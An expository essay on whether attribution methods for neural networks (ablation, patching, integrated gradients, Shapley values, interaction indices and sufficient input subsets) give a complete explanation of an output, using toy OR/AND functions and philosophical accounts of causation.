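# Whether attribution methods for neural networks yield one complete explanation of an output

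## What it means for an explanation of an output to be complete

A neural network is a program that takes in numbers representing the pixels of an image or the words of a text, and multiplies and adds them in one layer after another. It ends with a score for each possible answer, such as "car" or "boat", or for each word that might come next in a sentence. An automatic training process, rather than an engineer, sets the numbers by which the network multiplies, so nobody knows in advance which parts of an input an output will depend on, or through which steps. Attribution methods are used to find this out afterwards, by assigning credit for one particular output to earlier parts of the computation.

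Attribution methods can assign credit for an output to input features, such as pixels or words, or to internal components, such as neurons (the single units of a layer) and attention heads (which carry information from one position in a text to another). *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes these methods as attempts to measure how much earlier variables in a network matter causally to later ones. Effects often have more than one cause. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that classifies photographs of cars. The network may rely on the body of the car, or on the highway in the background if the two usually appear together in its training photographs. A heat map that highlights the car body may be correct, but whether it is complete depends on whether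 the network also used the highway, and on what "complete" means.

### Baselines, ablation and patching

A contribution is always relative to a baseline, which is a reference input or activation. An activation is the value a component passes on during a run. The baseline for an image might be a black picture of the same size, and the baseline for a neuron might be zero or the neuron's average activation over many texts.

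The most direct way to measure a component's contribution is to change its activation and see how the output changes. In an ablation, the researcher replaces the activation with zero, an average or a value from another input. In patching, the researcher copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates patching with a language model that should continue "The manager" with "is" rather than "are". The researcher first runs the model on "The managers" and stores one component's activation, then runs it on "The manager" and measures the gap between the scores for "is" and "are". The researcher then repeats the run on "The manager", replacing the component's activation with the stored one. The change in the gap is the component's indirect effect on the output.

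The result of an ablation depends on the value that replaces the component's activation. Mueller notes that researchers generally regard zero as arbitrary unless it is the component's normal resting value. An average can also be a poor choice. If the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, their average is the centre, a state the pair never takes on any input. The effect of such an ablation may come as much from the unusual state as from the loss of the component.

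Using values from another real input avoids some of this trouble but narrows the question. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of the prompts "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". Patching activations from the Italian prompt into the French one can locate the components behind the difference between "Paris" and "Rome". It cannot locate the components that determine that the answer should be a city, because both prompts share that information and those components have the same values in both runs. Since swapping them changes nothing even if the output depends on them, an attribution can be complete only relative to a baseline.

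### Four meanings of "complete"

A person who calls an explanation complete may be making any of four claims.

An attribution method gives each input feature a score. The completeness axiom requires these scores to sum to the output minus the baseline output, so that they account for the whole difference and count no part of it twice.

In a complete explanation, the named features are sufficient for the output, meaning that the output stays the same if a researcher keeps those features as they are and changes the others. A sufficient set of features is called a minimal sufficient subset if no smaller part of it is also sufficient.

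The list is exhaustive, meaning that every cause of the output is on it.

An explanation is unique if no other explanation meets the same standard. For example, a set of scores is unique if no other scores obey the same rules, and a sufficient subset is unique if no other subset is sufficient.

Suppose the car network would output "car" from the body alone or from the highway alone, and a photograph contains both. Scores of one half for each cue sum to the correct total, but they don't show that either cue would have been enough. An explanation that includes only the body is sufficient, but it is neither exhaustive nor unique. An explanation that includes both cues is exhaustive, but it is larger than a minimal sufficient subset because one of the cues could be removed.

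An output can have more than one correct explanation even when the network has no redundant cause. Two people can correctly describe the same computation in different terms, just as they can describe one route by street names or by compass directions. Neither description leaves out a cause. In the photograph example, however, the network uses two cues, so an explanation that mentions only one does leave out a cause.

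The distinction affects how to interpret disagreements between methods. Sharkey and colleagues cite cases in which different approaches to the same phenomenon produced different interpretations, and they hold that a hypothesis fails when a second method of description yields a different result. This is sound advice against premature conclusions, but a different result refutes the hypothesis only if the phenomenon has just one correct explanation. If one researcher attributes an output to the car body and another attributes it to the highway, both may be right, and they would be wrong only to claim that nothing else contributed.

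### Three functions with the same output

A network with two inputs is enough to pull the four claims apart. Let x1 and x2 each be 0 or 1. In the run that needs explaining both are 1, and in the baseline both are 0. The network might compute any of these functions:

- OR: x1 + x2 − x1x2
- AND: x1x2
- average: (x1 + x2) / 2

OR, AND and the average all give 1 in the actual run and 0 at the baseline, so their outputs differ only when one input is 1 and the other is 0. Removing an input means resetting it to 0 while the other stays at 1. The output then stays at 1 under OR, falls to 0 under AND, and falls to 1/2 under the average. Supplying an input means starting from the baseline and setting only that input to 1. The output then rises to 1 under OR, stays at 0 under AND, and rises to 1/2 under the average.

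| Function | Output with both inputs at 1 | Drop after removing one input | Gain from supplying one input alone | Interaction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OR | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Average | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Removing one input at a time makes each input of OR appear to contribute nothing and each input of AND appear to account for the entire output. Supplying one input at a time gives the opposite result. The contributions should sum to 1, the difference to be explained, but neither test gives that total for either function. The drops from removing inputs sum to 0 for OR and 2 for AND, and the gains from supplying them sum to 2 for OR and 0 for AND. Only averaging each input's drop and gain gives the right total, because each input then receives 1/2 in both functions.

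The last column holds the part of the joint effect that the separate effects do not add up to. For a function f it is

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0).

For OR this is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1: the inputs duplicate one another, so together they achieve less than their separate gains would suggest. For AND it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1, because neither input achieves anything without its partner. For the average it is 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 0 = 0, and each input makes the same difference whatever the other does. The interaction is also exactly the gap between the two tests, since

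f(1,1) − f(0,1) = [f(1,0) − f(0,0)] + interaction.

The drop in the output when an input is removed equals the gain when that input is supplied alone, plus the interaction between the inputs. A researcher who runs only one of these tests cannot calculate the interaction. Two inputs have four combinations, but each further input doubles that number, so twenty inputs have more than a million.

Scores that obey the completeness axiom must assign the interaction to individual inputs. Integrated gradients and Shapley values, two common scoring methods, split it equally here, so each input gets 1/2 under all three functions. These scores satisfy the axiom each time, but they don't show whether one input duplicates the other or both are needed. They also aren't the only scores that satisfy it, since 1 and 0, or 2 and −1, would sum to the same output.

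Sufficient subsets do separate OR from AND. Under OR, x1 alone fixes the output at 1, and so does x2, so there are two minimal sufficient subsets of one input each. Under AND, the only minimal sufficient subset is the pair. The average has the same single subset as AND if the output must stay at exactly 1, but if any output of at least 1/2 is acceptable, either input suffices, as under OR. The number of minimal sufficient subsets can therefore depend on the threshold. Researchers routinely use such thresholds. Mueller observes that they measure effects on a continuous scale and then keep only the components whose effect exceeds some arbitrary threshold.

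OR also shows how two descriptions can differ without identifying different causes. Its output is the larger of x1 and x2, which equals x1 + x2 − x1x2 at all four combinations of inputs. Writing down both formulas does not reveal a second cause, whereas finding that x1 and x2 are each sufficient does. The formulas are equivalent only over the inputs considered. When both inputs are 1/2, the larger is 1/2 but x1 + x2 − x1x2 is 3/4, so two descriptions that agree on every permitted input may give different values when a method passes through values in between.

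### Dependence, sufficient conditions and redundant causes

The removal test has a long history in philosophy. Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, built a theory of causation on David Hume's remark that without the cause the effect would never have existed. Event e depends causally on event c when two conditionals hold: if c had occurred, e would have occurred, and if c had not occurred, e would not have occurred. When both events happened, the first conditional is automatically true, so only the second needs to be tested. A single ablation tests for this relation, which is called counterfactual dependence.

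Nobody can rerun history to test such a conditional, so Lewis explained what makes it true by comparing possible worlds, or ways things might have gone. The conditional holds if some world with neither c nor e is closer to the actual world than any world with e but without c. This is easier in a neural network because, as Mueller points out, the researcher has access to every value and connection, and can set a component to another value and rerun the computation. The remaining philosophical problem is which value to choose.

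Lewis wanted a broad notion of cause. People often pick out one cause as "the" cause because it is abnormal, blameworthy or under human control, but Lewis asked what makes something one of the causes at all. An exhaustive explanation needs this broader notion. Dependence alone is not enough to identify every cause. When both inputs to an OR gate are on, removing either one leaves the output unchanged, but removing both turns it off. This is possible because adding a condition to the "if" clause of a counterfactual can reverse the result. Collins, Hall and Paul, in *Counterfactuals and Causation*, give the example of a match that would light if someone struck it, but would not light if someone struck it in the absence of oxygen. Results from single removals therefore cannot establish what a joint removal would do.

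*Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) takes a different approach, starting from sufficiency. In its example, experts conclude that a short-circuit caused a house fire. The short-circuit was not necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. It was not sufficient either, because nothing would have burned without flammable material nearby, or with a working sprinkler in the right place. On this analysis, the experts mean that the short-circuit was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the fire, and that no other sufficient set was present. This makes it an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. In symbols, A is an INUS condition of a result when "(A and X) or Y" is necessary and sufficient for it, but neither A nor X is sufficient alone. X stands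 for the other conditions that must accompany A, and Y for all the other ways the result can come about.

AND and OR each show only part of this formula. Both inputs of AND must be on for it to output 1, while either input of OR is enough by itself. Mackie covers such reduced cases with the phrase "at least an INUS condition". The full form appears in a network with four inputs that outputs 1 when x1 and x2 are both on, or when x3 and x4 are both on. If only the first pair is on, removing x1 switches the output off. If all four are on, every input belongs to a sufficient set, but removing any single input changes nothing, so an explanation based on removing inputs one at a time would be empty.

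Mackie also described in general terms what a baseline does. He held that causal claims are relative to a "causal field", the range of cases within which one looks for a difference. Exposure to radiation may explain why a man has skin cancer now and did not have it before, but not why he has it when other men with the same exposure do not, because the exposure is then part of the field. For the same reason, a patching experiment on the two prompts about capitals does not detect the contribution of the information they share.

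Philosophers speak of overdetermination when two or more causes act at once and each is sufficient for the effect on its own. In the usual example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. In the version Mueller uses, the rocks arrive together and the bottle shatters. It would still have shattered if only one of them had thrown. If causation requires counterfactual dependence, the uncomfortable result is that neither throw broke the bottle.

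Philosophers disagree about how to describe this. Mackie considered two bullets passing through a man's heart simultaneously. He thought people rightly hesitate to say that either bullet caused the death, since only the two together meet his conditions for a cause. Lewis set symmetrical cases aside because, he wrote, "I lack firm naive opinions about them." Schaffer (2003), in *Overdetermining Causes*, argues that each rock is a cause in its own right, because knowing about one throw is enough to predict that the window will break and to explain why it did. He adds that a harder throw would break it more forcefully, and that a court would not acquit one vandal because of the other.

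One objection is that a cause should raise the probability of its effect, and a second rock cannot raise the probability that a window breaks if the first has already brought it to 1. Schaffer replies that this test would also rule out undoubted causes. For example, a weak thrower may step in ahead of a strong but hesitant one and break the window, even though stepping in made the window less likely to break. This reply seems to me to weaken the simple probability test enough to defeat the objection, but attribution methods do not depend on resolving the dispute.

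[Correction to the last sentence above, which came out garbled. It should read: "The reply undermines the simple probability test, though an attribution method does not need the dispute resolved."]

Whether the two rocks are two causes or one joint cause, a list that contains only one of them, or neither, is not exhaustive.

A further objection is that the case is impossible, because two rocks break a window slightly differently from one, so each was necessary for exactly this shattering. Schaffer replies that by so strict a standard, a dog baying in the distance becomes a cause of a murder, since its sound slightly changes how the murder happens. With a network, we must also choose how strictly to define the outcome. Almost every component contributes to the output if it is defined as an exact score, but two components may each be enough if it is defined as the word with the highest score.

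In preemption, by contrast, one event produces the effect and keeps another from producing it. In an example from Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004), Suzy and Billy both throw rocks accurately at a bottle, but Suzy throws a split second earlier. Her rock shatters the bottle before his arrives. Suzy's throw is clearly a cause and Billy's is not, yet the bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown. Lewis handled some cases of this kind by tracing a chain of events, each dependent on the one before. Hall shows that this approach fails here, because if Suzy's rock were stopped at any point in its flight, Billy's would still break the bottle. He concludes that "cause" covers two relations, dependence and production, and that Suzy's throw produces the shattering even though the shattering does not depend on it.

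ILLC's *Responses to overdetermination* (2024) sets out Joseph Halpern's model of the story, in which Suzy's rock hits if she throws, Billy's hits if he throws and Suzy's does not hit, and the bottle shatters if either rock hits. Halpern's definition of a cause lets the examiner remove a possible cause while holding other variables at their actual values. If the examiner removes Suzy's throw and holds fixed that Billy's rock did not hit, the bottle does not shatter. Holding variables at their actual values never makes the shattering depend on Billy's throw.

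The model translates directly into a small network. Let x1 and x2 be the throws and h1 and h2 two internal components that register the hits:

h1 = x1, h2 = x2(1 − h1), output = h1 + h2.

Substitution gives x1 + x2 − x1x2, which is OR. A network with preemption inside it can therefore have the same outputs as one with overdetermination, the same results when inputs are removed or supplied, and the same interaction of −1. No experiment on the inputs that records only the output can distinguish them. The two networks differ in h2, which under preemption is 0 while both inputs are on and rises to 1 when x1 is removed, whereas with two simultaneous causes it is 1 in both cases. Mueller classifies the backup heads of language models as preemption because they take over when other heads fail. To check such a claim, a researcher has to measure the second component before and after removing the first.

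## Scores that add up to the output: integrated gradients and Shapley values

The gradient of an output with respect to an input feature is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly. Training a network already involves computing gradients, so they cost little, and a simple attribution method takes the gradient, or the gradient times the feature's value, as the feature's score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how this fails in a network with a single input:

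f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The output therefore rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. Suppose that x is 2 and the baseline is 0. Only x can have raised the output from 0 to 1, yet the gradient at x = 2 is 0 because the function is flat there. This failure is called gradient saturation. It resembles removing one input from OR, because in both cases there is more than enough evidence for the output and losing a little of it makes no difference.

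Sundararajan and colleagues therefore require a method to give a feature a non-zero score whenever the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. They also require implementation invariance: two networks that produce the same output for every input must receive the same scores, even if they compute that output differently. Two earlier methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, avoid saturation by comparing the input with a baseline, but they break implementation invariance.

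Implementation invariance is a drawback for anyone who wants a list of causes. The small network with preemption has exactly the same outputs as OR, so an implementation-invariant method must score the two alike, even though only one of them contains two causes acting at once.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, collects gradients along the whole straight line from the baseline to the input. For a network F, an input x and a baseline x′, the score of feature i is

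IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average gradient along the line between them, and the factor in front is the change in the feature's value. In the saturated example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so its average is 1/2. The feature changes by 2, so its score is 1, which is the full change in the output.

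The completeness axiom follows from the chain rule of calculus. As α increases, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all features, of (xᵢ − xᵢ′) times the gradient for feature i. Integrating this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives F(x) − F(x′), and integrating each feature's term gives that feature's score, so the scores sum to F(x) − F(x′). Computers approximate the integral with a finite number of steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 calls to the network are enough.

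For OR, written as x1 + x2 − x1x2, the gradient for x1 is 1 − x2. Both inputs equal α on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the score is the integral of 1 − α, which is 1/2. For AND, the gradient is x2, and the integral of α is also 1/2. For the average, the gradient is 1/2 throughout, so the score is again 1/2. By symmetry, x2 receives the same scores, so all three functions get (1/2, 1/2). Along the line, the gradient for OR falls steadily from 1 to 0 while the gradient for AND rises from 0 to 1, a difference that would distinguish the two functions but is lost in the integral.

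The straight line is only one possible path. If x1 goes from 0 to 1 before x2 moves, x1 receives all the credit under OR and none under AND, and the scores still sum to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight line by symmetry, the rule that two features with interchangeable roles and the same values should receive the same score. They argue that integrated gradients is the only path method that guarantees this. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they give four new sets of axioms that each single out the method within a class of attribution methods. Even a valid proof of this kind shows only that no other scores obey the chosen rules, and doesn't establish whether the output had one cause or several.

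### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who produced it together. In attribution the players are features and the payout is the output. Start with every feature absent, add the features one at a time in some order, and record how much the output changes as each arrives. The Shapley value of a feature is its average contribution over all possible orders. If N is the set of all n features and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present, the formula is

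φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S arrive before i.

Completeness follows here without calculus. In any single order, the contributions are successive steps from v(∅), the output with nothing present, to v(N), so they sum to v(N) − v(∅), and averaging over orders preserves that sum. Under OR, the first input added contributes 1 and the second contributes 0. Under AND, the first contributes 0 and the second 1. Under the average function, each contributes 1/2 in either order. Each input comes first in half of the orders, so the scores are again (1/2, 1/2) for all three functions.

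In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) brought six attribution methods, three of which already used Shapley values, into a single framework called SHAP. They treat an explanation as a small model that starts from a base value and adds one fixed number for each feature present. They prove that only Shapley values give such a model three properties: it matches the network's output for the actual input, it gives absent features no credit, and it never lowers a feature's score when that feature's contribution to the network's output grows.

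The toy functions show that the completeness axiom constrains an explanation only at the baseline and at the input being explained. With scores of 1/2 and 1/2, the small model correctly predicts 0 when no input is on and 1 when both are on, for all three functions. With one input on, it predicts 1/2, which is right for the average but wrong for OR, which gives 1, and for AND, which gives 0.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also give different scores for the same computation, even though both sets of scores add up to the change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients attributes the whole change to x1, because x1 is the smaller input along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each input 1/2, because the output stays at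 0 until both inputs have changed from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

Shapley values also depend on what it means for a feature to be absent. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the expected output given only the features in S. Suppose that a network's output depends only on the car body, but that half the training photographs show a car on a highway and the other half show neither. The expected output is 1/2 when no features are known, and 1 once either the body or the highway is known to be present. Each therefore scores 1/4, so the highway gets half the credit even though it has no effect on the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites two earlier papers that found large scores for irrelevant features in this version of SHAP. Lundberg and Lee's practical approximations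 treat features as independent. This removes the false credit here, but it requires running the network on combinations, such as a car without a highway, that may never have appeared in training.

Exact Shapley values require the output for every subset of features, so the number of calls to the network doubles with each added feature. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and adding them one at a time in even a single order would take 10,000 calls. Lundberg and Lee reduce the computation with Kernel SHAP, which estimates all the scores together by fitting a weighted linear regression to the network's outputs for a sample of subsets.

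### What a score reveals about changing a feature

People who use these scores often want to know what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a study of clinical trials in which the researchers read Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the overall hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival. That inference can fail. Suppose a network has two inputs and outputs 1 when exactly one is on and 0 otherwise. With both on, the output is the same as at the baseline, where both are off, and both Shapley values are 0. Yet switching off either input raises the output to 1.

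Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the problem is general. They consider a user who wants to know how a model's output responds as one feature changes near its present value. The user has a starting hypothesis, for example that the output stays flat, and an alternative, for example that it rises. The user sees only the attribution scores and may use any rule, even a random one, to choose between the two. Specificity is the probability that the rule keeps the starting hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that the rule rejects it when the alternative is true. Both are worst cases over every model that fits the hypothesis in question. A coin toss gives 1/2 for each, and always rejecting the starting hypothesis gives a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1, so guessing without the scores gives a total of 1. They prove that no rule can guarantee a total above 1 if the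 attribution method is complete and linear.

Linearity here means that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature receives the score it would have received alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear. The theorem also assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave in the hypothesised way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Networks built from ReLUs can meet this condition, but a class of purely linear models does not.

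Comparing the saturated function, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with x/2, again at x = 2 with baseline 0, shows the idea of the proof. Both functions rise from 0 to 1 between the baseline and the input, so a complete method gives x a score of 1 in both. Near x = 2, however, the first function is flat and the second has a slope of 1/2.

The general proof constructs such a pair for any two hypotheses the user wants to tell apart about the model's behaviour near the input. For each hypothesis, it uses a model that behaves that way near the input and depends only on the feature in question. Linearity and completeness together then make the feature's score equal to the output minus the average baseline output. Changing the function outside the neighbourhood changes the baseline output, so the score can be set to any chosen value. The two models can therefore have the same score, and no rule based on the score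 can separate them.

Integrated gradients was designed to account for the climb that the gradient at x = 2 misses. For the same reason, its score doesn't show that the function is flat around x = 2. The plain gradient is 0 for the flat function and 1/2 for the other, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always suffices to answer this kind of question when the neighbourhood is small enough.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether a worst-case theorem matters for networks that people train in practice. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of which were tables (on wines, credit approval, chess endings, bacterial proteins and the age of abalone) and three of which were collections of small images. For 20 test examples per network, they asked whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually responsive to the feature.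 They obtained the true answers by varying the feature within 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case.

On the tabular data, three methods that use only the model's behavior near the input sometimes did much better: the plain gradient; SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input; and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to outputs near the input. On images, all the methods performed close to chance. The networks were small, and SHAP had to treat blocks of pixels as units on images, so the experiments are better evidence about the two tasks than about large models. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved an average-case result for a very simple family of curves, where a complete and linear score has the wrong sign for at least a quarter of the models.

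The scores can still accurately describe the change from the baseline. In the saturated example, x raised the output from 0 to 1, so its score of 1 is correct. But the theorem shows that the same score can't be relied on to predict the effect of a small change to the input. The theorem doesn't apply when users know enough about their model or its training to rule out the problematic cases, and it doesn't identify which real models meet that condition.

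The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend is to define the question precisely and put it to the model directly. To learn whether an output responds to a feature, change the feature many times at random and watch the output. If no model under consideration changes faster than a known rate L, and the question is whether a change of up to δ in the feature can move the output by at least ε, then n trials never raise a false alarm and detect a real response with probability at least

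1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials give a probability of about 92% for one feature. For ten features at once, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that exceeding 90% takes roughly 20,000 trials. The number grows exponentially with the number of features, so querying the model directly is better suited to checking a few suspected features than to searching for every cause.

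### When two directions are equally good

Recourse means telling a person how to change an input to get a better decision. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) treat the scores as a direction in which to move the input. An attribution method is recourse sensitive if its scores point towards a sufficient improvement whenever the person can reach one within a distance δ. It is robust if a small change in the input never makes the scores jump. Fokkema and colleagues prove that for any reasonable way of measuring improvement, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties.

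The function f(x) = x² shows why. Suppose someone wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can move x by at most 2. At x = −1 only a move to the left works, so the score must be negative. At x = 1 only a move to the right works, so it must be positive. Between −3/4 and 3/4 either direction works. A continuous score must equal 0 somewhere in that range, and there it gives no direction even though both would work.

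Fokkema and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a website that checks profile pictures. The check measures the squared difference between the brightness of the person and the background, and rejects pictures with too little contrast. For one rejected picture, the gradient-based methods gave every pixel a score of 0, SHAP gave a barely visible negative score everywhere, and a version of LIME gave every pixel the same large positive score. Adjusting the pixels according to any of these scores would not have changed the contrast.

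The theorem does not apply to some models. If a person wants to reach one side of a linear classifier's decision boundary, the nearest point on that side is always unique, and the direction towards it changes smoothly. For other models, Fokkema and colleagues suggest returning a set that contains many or all of the useful directions. At x = 0 the set would include both left and right, so the method would not have to choose one or average them to 0. They present this as a preliminary idea and do not build such a method.

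The two directions are ways of changing an output in the future, so they do not show that the present output had two causes. The theorem shows that an explanation limited to one direction will sometimes leave out another that is just as good.

### Reporting interactions as well

OR and AND receive the same scores because each score includes half of the interaction. One response is to report the interaction separately. The smallest addition is a Shapley residual, which measures how far a feature's contributions depart from those of any purely additive model. The residual is zero for the average, but it has the same size for OR and AND, so its size indicates that there is an interaction but not which kind.

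Interaction indices give scores to groups of features. The interaction of two features is an alternating sum, which these indices extend to groups of any size. The simplest, the Möbius index, calculates this sum with every other feature absent. The Shapley-Taylor index scores groups only up to a chosen maximum size and divides any larger interactions among the groups of that size. The Möbius and Shapley-Taylor indices are identical when there are two features and the maximum size is two.

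Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, list formulas for ten interaction and single-feature indices, among them an OR index, which builds a function out of ORs where the Möbius index builds it out of ANDs. Applied to the toy functions, these indices give the following values:

| Function | Integrated gradients and Shapley: x1, x2 | Möbius and Shapley-Taylor: x1, x2, pair | OR index: x1, x2, pair |
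|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OR | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1, −1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| AND | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, −1 |
| Average | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |

Every entry in the table sums to 1, and both kinds of interaction index distinguish the three functions, but with opposite conventions. A score of 1 for the pair means "both needed" in the Möbius column and "either is enough" in the OR column. Both columns fully describe the same functions, but a reader who doesn't know which index produced a score can mistake overdetermination for its opposite.

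If the Shapley-Taylor index only scores groups up to a limited size, different functions can still receive the same scores. For example, a three-way AND outputs 1 only when all three inputs are on. With a maximum group size of two, the index gives 0 to each input and 1/3 to each pair. A function that adds 1/3 for every pair that is on receives the same scores, but it outputs 1/3 when two inputs are on, while the AND outputs 0. To rule out such confusions in general, the index would have to score groups of every size, and n features form 2ⁿ − 1 groups.

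That number is the practical obstacle for language models, whose inputs may contain hundreds of words. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) give the example of a film review containing "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score each word separately give "never" and "fails" positive scores, although the positive meaning comes from the two words together. Earlier interaction methods could handle about 20 features. Their method, SPEX, handles about 1,000 by assuming that only a few interactions matter.

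The method hides different selections of words from the model and records each output. It treats the output as a sum of terms, one for each group of words, where the sign of each term depends on whether an odd or even number of the group's words are present. This is called a Fourier transform. Kang and colleagues choose the selections using an error-correcting code, a scheme for recovering messages sent over a noisy line, and decode the outputs to find the few groups with large terms. Butler and colleagues report that this takes about 20,000 runs of the model for 100 features and groups of up to five, although there are some ten billion possible interactions.

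To test the explanation, Kang and colleagues hid words at random and measured how much of the variation in the output it could predict, which they call faithfulness. On long inputs, SPEX improved on single-feature methods by up to 20%. In one question-answering example with 128 sentences, the most important group of three contained exactly the sentences human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

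Kang and colleagues also describe an image model given a picture of a dog playing with a basketball. Patches showing the dog and the ball had a positive interaction, and patches showing different parts of the dog had negative ones, which they interpreted as redundancy. That interpretation is plausible here, but a negative interaction alone doesn't establish redundancy. A function that outputs −x1x2 has a pair interaction of −1, the same as OR, yet neither input changes the output alone. In another of their cases, GPT-4o mini usually answered a modified trolley problem wrongly, and a negative interaction among four words, including "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Concluding that one feature duplicates another also requires knowing the effect of each feature alone.

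ProxySPEX reduces the computation by a factor of about ten. Butler and colleagues noticed that when a group of features has a large interaction, smaller groups within it usually do too. In 20 samples each from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, more than 80% of the groups obtained by dropping one feature from an important group were also important. Decision trees pick up such nested patterns easily, so ProxySPEX trains a set of them to imitate the model's outputs on partly hidden inputs, then extracts the interactions from the trees. Across four datasets, the explanations were about 15% to 25% more faithful than those from the best single-feature method. About 200 terms were enough for sentiment and captioning. Butler and colleagues concede that trees do worse when interactions are few but not nested. An example is the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is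 on, because its Fourier sum has a term for the pair but none for either input alone.

The newest of these methods is ProxySHAP, from *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026). It also imitates the model with decision trees, but it calculates the interactions from the trees much faster and can then estimate the imitation's errors and correct for them. In tests on 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and an older regression method, often by orders of magnitude. The correction's statistical noise grows roughly as n^(k−1) for groups of up to k features, so Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features or for very large numbers of runs. They could calculate exact answers by brute force only for up to 25 features. Beyond that, they tested mostly on models whose structure gives the answer directly.

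Such methods depend on most interactions being negligible, and some evidence suggests that they are. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) reports that, on 20 randomly selected inputs, a small number of interactions in several language models of 3 to 7 billion parameters were relatively large and the vast majority were close to zero.

The assumption fails when the input is heavily redundant. Suppose ten sentences in a document each contain the answer to a question, and a model succeeds if it can read any one of them. The OR index describes this with a single term, but the Fourier sum needs 1,023 terms besides the constant, each of size 1/1,024. Hiding sentences at random also rarely reveals the dependence. If each sentence has an even chance of being hidden, all ten are hidden together about once in 1,024 trials. Butler and colleagues measured faithfulness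 on 1,000 trials per input, so an explanation that omitted all ten sentences would lose accuracy on about one trial per input.

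## Images and texts with several sufficient parts

If any one of ten sentences in a document is enough to answer a question, a list of ten separate sufficient subsets describes this better than ten equal scores. Several algorithms search for such subsets by hiding most of an input and looking for small parts that still lead the network to the same decision.

### Searching backwards through the features

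Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, call these parts sufficient input subsets. Their algorithm needs a network output, such as the probability of a class, and a threshold τ that the output must reach for the decision to count as the same. To hide a feature, it replaces the feature's value with the average over the data. The search then has three steps:

1. Start with every feature visible. Find the feature whose removal leaves the output highest, hide it and add it to a list. Repeat until every feature is hidden.
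2. Go through the list from the end, revealing the last-hidden features first, until the output reaches τ. The visible features are the first subset.
3. Hide that subset for good and repeat both steps on the other features. Stop when all the features that are left no longer reach τ together.

The search starts from the full input and removes features, because features can interact. When the output is the AND of two inputs, neither input raises it alone, so a search that began by adding the most useful feature would have no basis for choosing one. The first step continues after the output falls below τ, because the output may rise again as more features are removed. Finding k subsets among p features takes on the order of p²k runs of the network.

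For OR, the algorithm returns two subsets of one input each, and for AND it returns one subset containing both inputs. In a beer review that a network rated positively for aroma, the algorithm found three separate groups of words, each enough on its own for the positive rating.

Carter and colleagues prove that no single feature can be dropped from any of the subsets, and that hiding all the subsets together changes the decision. They call the second property a form of completeness, but the list may still omit some sufficient subsets. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, describes a hand-written model that scores a beer's taste from the review "Tastes good, refreshing." The model needs the word "Tastes" and at least one of the two positive words, so the minimal sufficient subsets are "Tastes" with "good" and "Tastes" with "refreshing".

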